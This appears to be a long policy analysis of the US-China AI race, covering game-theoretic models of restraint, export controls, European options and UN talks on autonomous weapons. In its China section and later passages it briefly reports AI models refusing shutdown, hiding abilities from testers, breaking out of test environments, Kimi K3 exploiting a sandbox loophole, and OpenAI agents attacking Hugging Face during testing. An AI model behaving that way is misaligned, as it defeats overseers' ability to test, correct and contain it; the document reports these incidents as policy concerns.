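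δ may be low because leaders are impatient or because they expect the race to end. Suppose a government would normally give the next quarter a weight of 0.9 but sees a 45% chance each quarter that somebody will build a system that settles the race for good. The threat of later punishment matters only if the race continues, so the effective weight is 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.5, which puts this government in the bottom row of the table. Its incentive to cheat is somewhat stronger still, because cheating may let it win before anyone can punish it. Two governments that expect a decisive breakthrough within a year would need to detect cheating very quickly, even if both normally plan decades ahead.

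A fixed end date is even worse. In the last quarter, restraint can't earn future cooperation, so both states race. They know this in the quarter before, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter back to the first. Abraham and colleagues explain that an unknown end date avoids this result. They also study a version in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks, could arrive in any round. When being first is worth more than the added risk, cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Countries then care more about their returns in the meantime, which favors cooperation if steady development yields more than racing.

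Jervis suggested breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones. That way, neither side loses much if the other cheats, and each can check the other's conduct before going further. He also thought inspections could help states already willing to cooperate. Inspections can relieve immediate worries and give warning of later trouble, though they cannot prove that a state will stay peaceful.

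Fast detection matters less when the perceived danger is higher. At D = 400, a state that cheats on a Careful rival gets 32 points instead of 42, so it loses by cheating even if nobody finds out. It may still want inspections, mainly to reassure itself about the other side. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a model of two profit-seeking firms. At high risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace however long their progress stays hidden, while at intermediate risk they can do so only if that progress is revealed soon enough.

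Autonomous weapons probably belong nearer the low end of the scale, since a malfunction does the rival governments little harm compared with losing a battle, unless it starts a larger war. This makes a prisoner's dilemma likely, so an agreement to limit such weapons would have to rely on repeated dealings and each army's ability to detect the other's violations, not just on trust in the other side's good intentions.

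### When speed helps everyone

The example assumes that speed brings the two states no shared benefits. If both switch from Careful to Fast, each still has a 50% chance of winning, and only the risk of disaster rises. But faster AI development might bring new medicines and economic growth to both countries, and people who favour racing can reasonably object that the example leaves this out.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) oppose the race but make a related point. Countries that agree to have fewer missiles can spend the savings on schools or hospitals, but a country that gives up frontier models also gives up much of their civilian benefit. They therefore regard AI disarmament as hopeless and propose that the United States and China build the world's best AI lab together.

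If the shared benefits of speed are large and the danger is small, racing may leave both sides better off, and there is no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both choose unsafe development do better in a single round than two who both choose safe development. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safe development expect 59 points each, while two who always choose unsafe development expect 68 each unless the accumulated risk wipes out their gains. Mutual safety is better only if the probability of that loss exceeds about 13%.

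Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face the same trade-off. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the more capable firm gets too far ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing generally means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and government can keep up. At low risk, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each would earn more by racing even after allowing for the danger. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high risk only pacing is. Greater patience favours pacing, and so does faster progress in safety, which suggests that safety research can make a slowdown more attractive to competitors as well as technically easier.

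### How much winning is worth

All the boundaries in the worked example depend on how D compares with the value of winning. If winning were worth 200 points instead of 100, the boundaries would move from 300 and 500 to 600 and 1,000.

But second place may also be worth something. If the loser gets 40 points, because it can copy the winner's work or buy its products, being first is worth only 60 points more than being second. The boundaries fall to 180 and 300, and the D = 200 game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, even though no one has become more afraid of disaster. If rivals usually catch up within months, the extra value of being first may be modest, although a few months could matter enormously if the leading system gave its owner a lasting military advantage. Abraham and colleagues note that coming second could even be better than coming first, since a follower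 can benefit from the leader's efforts.

Goldstein and Salib describe the opposite case, in which leaders believe that the winner will gain unassailable military dominance and that the loser could face annihilation in a war. Such beliefs make speed more attractive, but a country that sees itself falling behind might also attack before its rival finishes, a danger that the example ignores. The more a country stands to gain by winning, the more reason its rival has to stop it, so a government that justifies racing by stressing what the winner would gain also gives its rival a reason to attack.

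### States are not single players

The example treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses Careful or Fast. Abraham and colleagues make the same simplification and assume that countries guide what their firms do. In practice, American developers compete with each other as well as with China, and a firm worried about losing customers may hurry even if its government would rather it didn't. A government can slow its own firms by law, which removes the domestic race but not the race with other countries. If it can't or won't do so, its promise to another government provides little assurance.

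In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out that politicians have incentives of their own. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, and a policy whose benefits take decades to arrive may not help the governing party at the next one. In the repeated game, such a government acts as if δ were lower than the country's long-term interests would justify.

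### Leaders and followers

The two states in the worked example are evenly matched, but Roussel and colleagues study rivals that are not. Each state in their model either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make its work safe, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A paused state can still win, but its chances are lower if its rival races.

If the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the two states are level, their formulas imply that each state prefers a joint pause once the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Each would pause while its rival kept racing only if that harm reached about 8.9 times the value of a safe win.

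Now suppose that one state is far enough ahead to win 90% of the time when both behave alike. Once the potential harm is about equal to the value of winning, the leader will pause even if the follower races. The follower will keep racing against a paused leader until the potential harm reaches about 3.7 times that value. Between those two levels, the leader holds back while the follower tries to overtake it, so a deal that asks both to stop at the same time suits the leader much better than the follower.

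These figures should not be taken as forecasts. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15% risk is an estimate based on expert surveys, and the states in the model choose only once. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present, but argue that it may be growing because experts, the public and governments have become more worried since 2023. Open letters and opinion polls are reasonable evidence of worry, but much weaker evidence that a government would give up a lead.

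A leader's willingness to slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do next. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the risk is intermediate and a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it gets a value of 0.3396 times its initial profit. If it races immediately, it gets 0.3448 times its initial profit, about 1.5% more, so it races. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader could do better by waiting. A leader that has already advanced far beyond what its safety knowledge supports may not wait at all, because during a long pause it would lose growth and remain exposed to the danger it had already created.

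The follower is probably harder to persuade. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower develops at full speed until it has caught up, and both firms keep to a safe pace only after that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players took more risks when they were falling behind. The experiment's setting is artificial, and a government has more to consider than a player's score. Still, a country that is behind may not accept a freeze that keeps it there, so a leader that wants restraint may have to let its rival come closer or offer it something else in return.

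## What the United States, China and Europe want

American officials want to keep a lead in AI, and Chinese officials want no other country to hold a lead it could use against China. Both governments also say people must stay in control of the technology. The European Union is far from leading and would gain most from rules that bind the other two. These aims leave room for some agreements, but they conflict badly over any that would slow one side down.

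### The United States

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). He compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. He also promised to "encourage" AI, "not rein it in" (Mint, *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*). Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, were about to ask the UN for the kind of oversight Trump had just rejected.

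Trump's reason is competition with China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who manages the AI relationship with Beijing, has explained this most fully. He said on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", and the large American defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). In November he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

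There is a serious safety argument for keeping the lead in AI. The country with the most capable models encounters new dangers first, and its government can hold a model back before anyone else has one like it. A government whose companies have fallen behind can restrict only the less dangerous models. The US government has already used this power. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that it runs an unofficial licensing system for frontier models through export controls, banning some models and limiting others to approved users. The Trump administration does not want other governments to have a say in how it restricts these models.

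American officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had extracted billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The Straits Times reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government might have known. Bessent told a congressional committee that distilling was "a polite scientific word for steal" (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). China replied that the United States was suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety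 strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. He regards this as a sign of distillation, but adds that distillation reproduces only part of the training process. Suspicion of copying makes safety work harder to share, because an official who thinks Chinese laboratories copy whatever they can query will hesitate to give them detailed test results.

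The administration has nevertheless accepted some cooperation that would not require American developers to slow down. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

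David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, however, said that China had "already rejected" a joint slowdown, and said of any Chinese promise to slow down, "We don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Some American sceptics object even to the talks. Drexel argues in *Promethean Rivalry* that Washington's emphasis on catastrophic risk lets China offer other countries a more hopeful vision of AI and cedes influence to what he considers China's more dangerous safety culture.

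### China

Chinese authorities released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. National Technical Committee 260, which sets cybersecurity standards, drew it up under the direction of China's internet regulator. It is guidance, not a statute. In it, the committee warns that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads.

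The committee also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The breakouts closely resemble the American incidents of the summer. The committee calls for early-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI always under human control, and for research into common rules on catastrophic risks. An official Chinese document thus expresses much the same concern that American researchers have.

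The committee's "first priority", however, is to promote innovation. The safety risks listed in its framework also include "certain countries" using export controls to cut others off from chips and software. Many Americans regard those controls as a safety measure. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, notes that Beijing's idea of AI safety also covers politically sensitive content. American negotiators have little reason to help with censorship, though they may be glad to share methods for detecting a model that deceives its testers.

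The United States and China also prefer different forums. Xi said in July that no single country should dominate AI. His foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play the main role, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone (PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). At the UN, China can seek support from the many countries that worry about depending on American technology. The Trump administration prefers to deal with Beijing directly. Even if the two governments agreed on a rule's content, they might disagree about who should adopt it.

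### The charge of "fearmongering"

In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Guo responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called Altman and Elon Musk's support for the idea a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was repeating a Chinese state newspaper, so his remark is better evidence of the official line than of what companies will do.

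The charge has some basis. In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and act against distillation, so a Chinese official could reasonably read the essay as a plan to keep China behind. But a developer can sincerely fear a technology and still want to stay ahead in it, and Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", as ABC News reports.

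Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, gave a different reason for Chinese doubts. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that worries American developers. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they can "also feel the risks". This could help explain why officials who share the concern on paper see no reason to slow down yet. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly suggests that governments may find rapid progress on global rules politically possible only in a crisis.

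Xu may be underestimating the models that China already has. Thorbecke cites a report from the American company Frontier Security that the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. The small number of reported Chinese incidents is also weak evidence that few have happened. VOA cites a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers had published model-specific safety results for only 3.6% of them. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot tell.

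### Open models

Publishing open models brings Chinese developers customers and influence despite the chip controls. MacCarthy cites an analyst who says Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. China also presents openness as the fairer approach, since any country can run and adapt an open model without an American company's permission.

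Beijing's support for open models may not extend to the most dangerous ones. National Technical Committee 260 criticises closed models because outsiders find them hard to audit, but also warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that no one can repair every copy. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk podcast, that Chinese developers already submit test results before a release and give the regulator access to the model. Most of that testing concerns political and social content. Sheehan expects regulators to add tests for hacking ability and to let government agencies and critical infrastructure operators repair their software before a wider release.

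If he is right, the two governments could end up with similar controls on their strongest models without negotiating. That would reduce the risk somewhat, but it would not assure either government that the other was applying its controls properly.

### The size of the gap

Estimates of how far China trails the United States range from about two months to nearly a year, partly because they measure different things. In July 2026 the American and British governments' AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities and judged it about six months behind American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On 31 July McGuire put the overall gap at six to eight months. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* gives two to three months for frontier models but does not explain where the figure comes from.

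Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Sputnik. This percentage cannot be converted into a lead in months. Two models may score nearly the same on a test that has become easy for both, even if only one of them can break into a well-defended network.

The American think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by February 2027, according to ChinaTalk. That would be about ten months after Mythos alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has promised such a model before the end of 2026, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

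The joint government assessment deserves the most weight because the two bodies tested a specific model's cyber capability. But that is only one part of the comparison, and Moonshot says that K3 performs about as well as the best American models. As of mid-2026, Chinese models seem to be roughly half a year behind the best American ones, though this estimate is uncertain.

### Export controls

Washington has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. The White House alleges that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the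 centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is about the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such companies. Suppliers also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list.

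Supporters regard the controls as a safety measure because the United States cannot regulate a Chinese developer but can make dangerous models slower and more expensive to build. McGuire argues that Washington probably cannot stop distillation, so it should deny Chinese companies the computing power they need for the rest of the training process. Supporters also argue that a longer lead could give American developers time to make a powerful model safe before a rival has one like it.

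Chinese officials have reasons to see the controls differently. The rule appeared just as Trump set off for China to meet Xi (*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026)), and the Chinese government called it coercion and interference, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Skandal um Nvidia* (2026). The Commerce Department said that the National Security Council and the Treasury had directed the writing of the rule. Bessent, who offers to exchange safety practices with China, runs the Treasury.

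The timing of the new data-centre licence is probably a smaller problem than the rule for who needs one. That rule depends on where a company's customers have their headquarters, not on how carefully those customers test their models, so a Chinese developer cannot escape the restriction by becoming safer. If the United States proposed that both countries slow down while these controls were in place, China would be agreeing to stay behind if it accepted. A licence that Chinese developers could earn by meeting a safety standard would make the safety argument more convincing in Beijing, but it would also help a military rival of the United States.

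It is unclear how well the controls work. Brundage and Werner believe the controls have slowed China's progress in catching up. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* concludes that decades of American technology restrictions failed to slow China, and mentions analysts who think the restrictions made China more self-reliant, but McGuire thinks China is becoming more dependent on American technology. If the White House is right about K3, Chinese developers still need American chips and can get them. The controls have probably slowed China somewhat, but this makes anyone safer only if American developers use the extra time for safety work instead of building the next model sooner.

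### Cooperation in a close race

Many people who want the United States to extend its lead in AI argue that a close race prevents cooperation, because a country only months ahead would soon lose its lead if it paused. They think a lead of years would make a pause possible, so the United States should widen the gap first and negotiate later, if at all.

The risk that a rival will catch up is a good objection to pausing alone. If the United States were seven months ahead and stopped improving its models while China continued at its usual speed, China would catch up in seven months. If the United States worked at half speed instead, China would need 14 months. With a lead of only two months, China would catch up in two months if the United States stopped and four if it worked at half speed. But if both countries slowed down equally, neither would gain on the other, however small the initial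 gap.

The problem with a joint slowdown is hidden cheating. If both countries agreed to work at half speed and China secretly worked at full speed, the United States would have up to 14 months to find out before losing a seven-month lead, but only four months before losing a two-month lead. A close race therefore makes fast detection more important, but it rules out an agreement only if neither side can detect cheating in time.

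A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues the opposite, that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, since cooperation could help both countries obtain transformative AI at about the same time. Neither side can be confident of winning a close race, but a small advantage may also tempt either one into a final sprint, especially if its leaders think the win would be permanent.

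Widening the lead first also has a drawback. The models of Roussel and colleagues suggested that a country far ahead may be more willing to pause, but that the country behind has less reason to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

In autumn 2026, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel and on human involvement in major military operations, although their AI capabilities were perhaps half a year apart. This modest cooperation also counts against the general claim that a close race rules out agreement. But neither measure slows AI development, so they don't show that the two countries would accept a limit on frontier models.

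### Who benefits from the story of a race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. The paper argues that American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to obtain lighter rules, government contracts and other favorable policies. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The investor Marc Andreessen used a similar argument against AI safety regulation. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, and each won large Pentagon contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case.

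This is good evidence that companies promoted the story and profited from it. But a company can benefit from a true claim, so its motives do not show whether China is racing.

The story has also helped people who wanted stricter policies. The Biden administration's chip controls grew partly out of a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. According to the article, two of the research organisations that influenced this thinking were funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

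By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace, and Trump was citing China as a reason to refuse. Bessent warned that the large laboratories were trying to capture their regulators, which would stifle smaller competitors. The theory that companies talk about China mainly to avoid regulation does not explain this partial reversal very well.

Some of the competition is real. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and was pursuing leadership for that reason (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). He doesn't speak for the government, but his account closely matches the American description of a race.

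The weakest part of the claim that countries are in an AI race is the idea that one of them will win permanently. The Cipher Brief argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a country a permanent advantage. It describes Chinese companies as competing mainly on price, quantity and speed of adoption. In that kind of contest, a country that loses a few months can make them up later. Leaders who expect a permanent winner will find restraint much harder to accept, so companies that exaggerate how final the race is may do more damage than those that exaggerate how close it is.

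### Europe and the middle powers

The European Union already has a binding law that covers frontier models, the AI Act. Washington rejects such a law, and Beijing discusses one mostly in general terms. European governments want other countries to adopt similar rules, and they fear that the United States and China will make decisions without them. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that other countries could lose influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race.

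The European Union depends on the companies it regulates. European businesses rely heavily on American models and chips, and an American export rule can affect them without their consent. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, for example, set a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips. The rule was never enforced, and it was the United States that decided to formally withdraw it in November 2026.

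Europe is also under pressure to loosen its AI Act. Companies complain that the law puts them at a disadvantage, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring software. EU lawmakers later agreed to a delay. The requirements for frontier developers are separate, but the delay gives American companies some reason to hope that further pressure will work. The Act also exempts military systems, so it gives the EU no leverage over autonomous weapons.

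PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for EU members to gain more power over AI developers by combining their market with those of countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa. Developers would have to accept testing before deployment and independent audits to sell in any of these markets. The governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and would agree on red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

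Countries could have more influence over AI developers if they adopted safety rules together. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in each of five countries, and following the rules would cost it $500 million a year. If only one country adopted them, the developer would make more money by leaving. If all five did, leaving them would cost it $1 billion a year, so it would comply. This works only while the countries stay together, and each will be tempted to offer an exemption in return for investment or cheaper access to the developer's AI.

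The middle powers could forbid their companies to use a Chinese open model, but they could not withdraw copies already downloaded. A test before deployment might also come too late, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Washington could retaliate by restricting chip exports. Brazil, which LaForge and Orr hope to recruit, is one of the five countries that the November rule singles out for licences.

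Even so, this may be Europe's best option. Most frontier developers want to sell widely, and independent audits would be useful even if they missed some dangers. The United States and China could also adopt a common standard set by the middle powers without appearing to accept each other's rules.

### The three positions compared

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Keep its lead over China | Develop AI freely under state control and prevent American dominance | Spread binding rules and keep a say in them |
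| Cooperation it accepts | Incident channel, exchange of testing practice, humans involved in major military operations | Incident channel, humans involved in major military operations, UN-led governance and shared standards | Binding duties on frontier developers, including its own |
| What it resists | International control of AI and a slowdown that might help China | A slowdown or set of rules that would keep it behind | Leaving safety to voluntary promises, though it has delayed some of its own rules |
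| Greatest fear | China pulls ahead, partly by copying American models | The United States cuts off its chips and monopolises AI | The two leading powers decide without it |
| Main source of leverage | The most capable models and the chips to build them | Widely used open models and a large domestic industry | Access to its market, especially if it joins with others |

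## Autonomous weapons: what states have and have not agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. By the end of November 2026 they had agreed on how to describe such a weapon and had given themselves two more years to write an instrument about it, but they had not agreed on any new legal limit.

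### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A future rule will apply only to weapons that meet its definition, so the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) argued about the definition for years. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

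On 4 September 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained how he read the final wording. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that a system's capabilities are what matter. The group had considered proposals to look at a weapon's purpose or primary function instead, but had not adopted them.

Many warships carry a gun that finds incoming missiles by radar and, once the crew has switched it to automatic, fires at them without further human approval. According to in den Bosch, the description of an autonomous weapon includes any system with the relevant capability when someone uses it. On that reading it covers this gun, even though the gun is purely defensive and a navy might argue that shooting down missiles isn't "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping that word,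 according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI. Meeting the description does not make the gun illegal, and few governments want to ban it.

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. If it searches for anything that matches a stored description of a tank, it meets the definition, because it selects the individual tank from a category that people have chosen. If it can attack only a column of vehicles that an officer has picked out, it appears to fall outside the definition. In den Bosch drew this line when he said that "specific group of targets" refers to targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves.

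Software that proposes targets for a person to approve also falls outside the definition, as long as nothing can be fired without that approval, even if the person has only a few seconds to decide. *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, summarises a report by The Guardian that the American military hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there. If one officer had approved 1,000 strikes in 24 hours without a break, the officer would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the work would have had over 14 minutes for each. Both cases fall outside the definition, although the second leaves far more time to notice a mistake.

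### Human control and the two-tier proposal

Campaigners and many governments want a rule requiring "meaningful human control". This means that a person must understand what a weapon is likely to do and be able to limit it, not merely press a button, though no definition has general support. A commander who lets a munition search for tanks over two square kilometres of empty desert for ten minutes can predict fairly well what it will hit. If the same munition may search a district full of villages for twelve hours, a convoy of refugees could arrive long after anyone last checked the area. Limits on area, duration and type of target are therefore a large part of control in practice.

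The experts' September text uses the phrase "control and human judgment" instead. Türkiye accepted this wording on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. That reservation is reasonable for the ship's gun, since a sailor can't approve each shot at a missile a few seconds away. But it also gives an army much freedom to decide how much control is enough.

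The two-tier proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and weapons designed or used to attack people directly, according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, an article in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior. In a working paper for the experts' last session, ICRC (2026) also recommended restricting the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature. A tank is always military, but a bridge or a lorry is a lawful target only in some circumstances, which may be much harder for a machine to recognise.

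Under these rules the ship's gun would stay legal, with some conditions. The loitering munition would be legal against tanks if its user could foresee its effects, but illegal if it targeted soldiers on foot. The software that proposes targets would need a separate rule about human checks. The September draft included such a rule until the American and Russian delegations had it removed during about 15 hours of amendments, according to *Росія не зняла заперечень*, from the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine.

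### The experts' report of 4 September

The CCW had previously failed to agree on a ban. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reported that the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the states that opposed one after eight years of debate. In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more cautious task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting its contents without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

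The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on the last evening, after in den Bosch had stopped the official clock. The report describes the weapons, confirms that humanitarian law applies to them, requires control and human judgment, and lists measures on risk and accountability. It recommends that the CCW's parties endorse these elements and decide by consensus what to do next.

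One deleted paragraph shows how the experts reached agreement. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it is treaty language. In den Bosch feared that the softer "should" would weaken duties that states already have, so he removed the whole paragraph, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted its removal because the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

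The report had consensus support, but when the parties met the following week to prepare for their November conference, they disagreed about what it was for. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria warned that another mandate merely to discuss would not settle anything. The United States praised the report and asked for several more years, with more meetings per year, to work out how existing law applies. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. Türkiye had already said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

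### The October vote

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China abstained, as did Iran and Saudi Arabia. No EU member voted against, and at most six abstained.

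The vote shows that very few governments are willing to oppose negotiations openly. It is weaker evidence of how many would accept limits on their own armies, because a General Assembly resolution is not binding. Support was narrower in Geneva the next month, where around 100 countries backed regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Part of the difference is that the CCW has 65 fewer members than the General Assembly.

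China's abstention fits its general position. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China practises calculated ambiguity, favouring a binding instrument "when the conditions have matured". China risks little by sounding open to a treaty while the United States and Russia are blocking one.

### The November conference

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia immediately objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Excélsior had earlier linked Russia's procedural campaign to a wish to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine. The delegates had to continue informally and never reviewed the convention.

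A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish within a year. In October, the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but he records specific changes to the wording.

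| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
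| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Under the final version of the mandate, the experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate because they must now write an instrument, not just its elements. But they will again need consensus, so any state that opposed a binding protocol in 2026 can block one in 2028.

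The consensus rule favoured the states that wanted the least change. The experts' old mandate was running out, so if the conference had ended without a decision, the CCW would have had no talks on these weapons. That would have been worse than a weak mandate for states that wanted a treaty, but states content with existing law had much less to fear from it and could hold out for longer. The majority therefore made nearly all the concessions.

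Russia did have something to lose if the subject left the CCW. In September it had told the other parties that the CCW was the best forum and that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. The majority could have let the conference fail and gone to the General Assembly, where Russia has no veto, but it chose to keep the major military powers in the talks.

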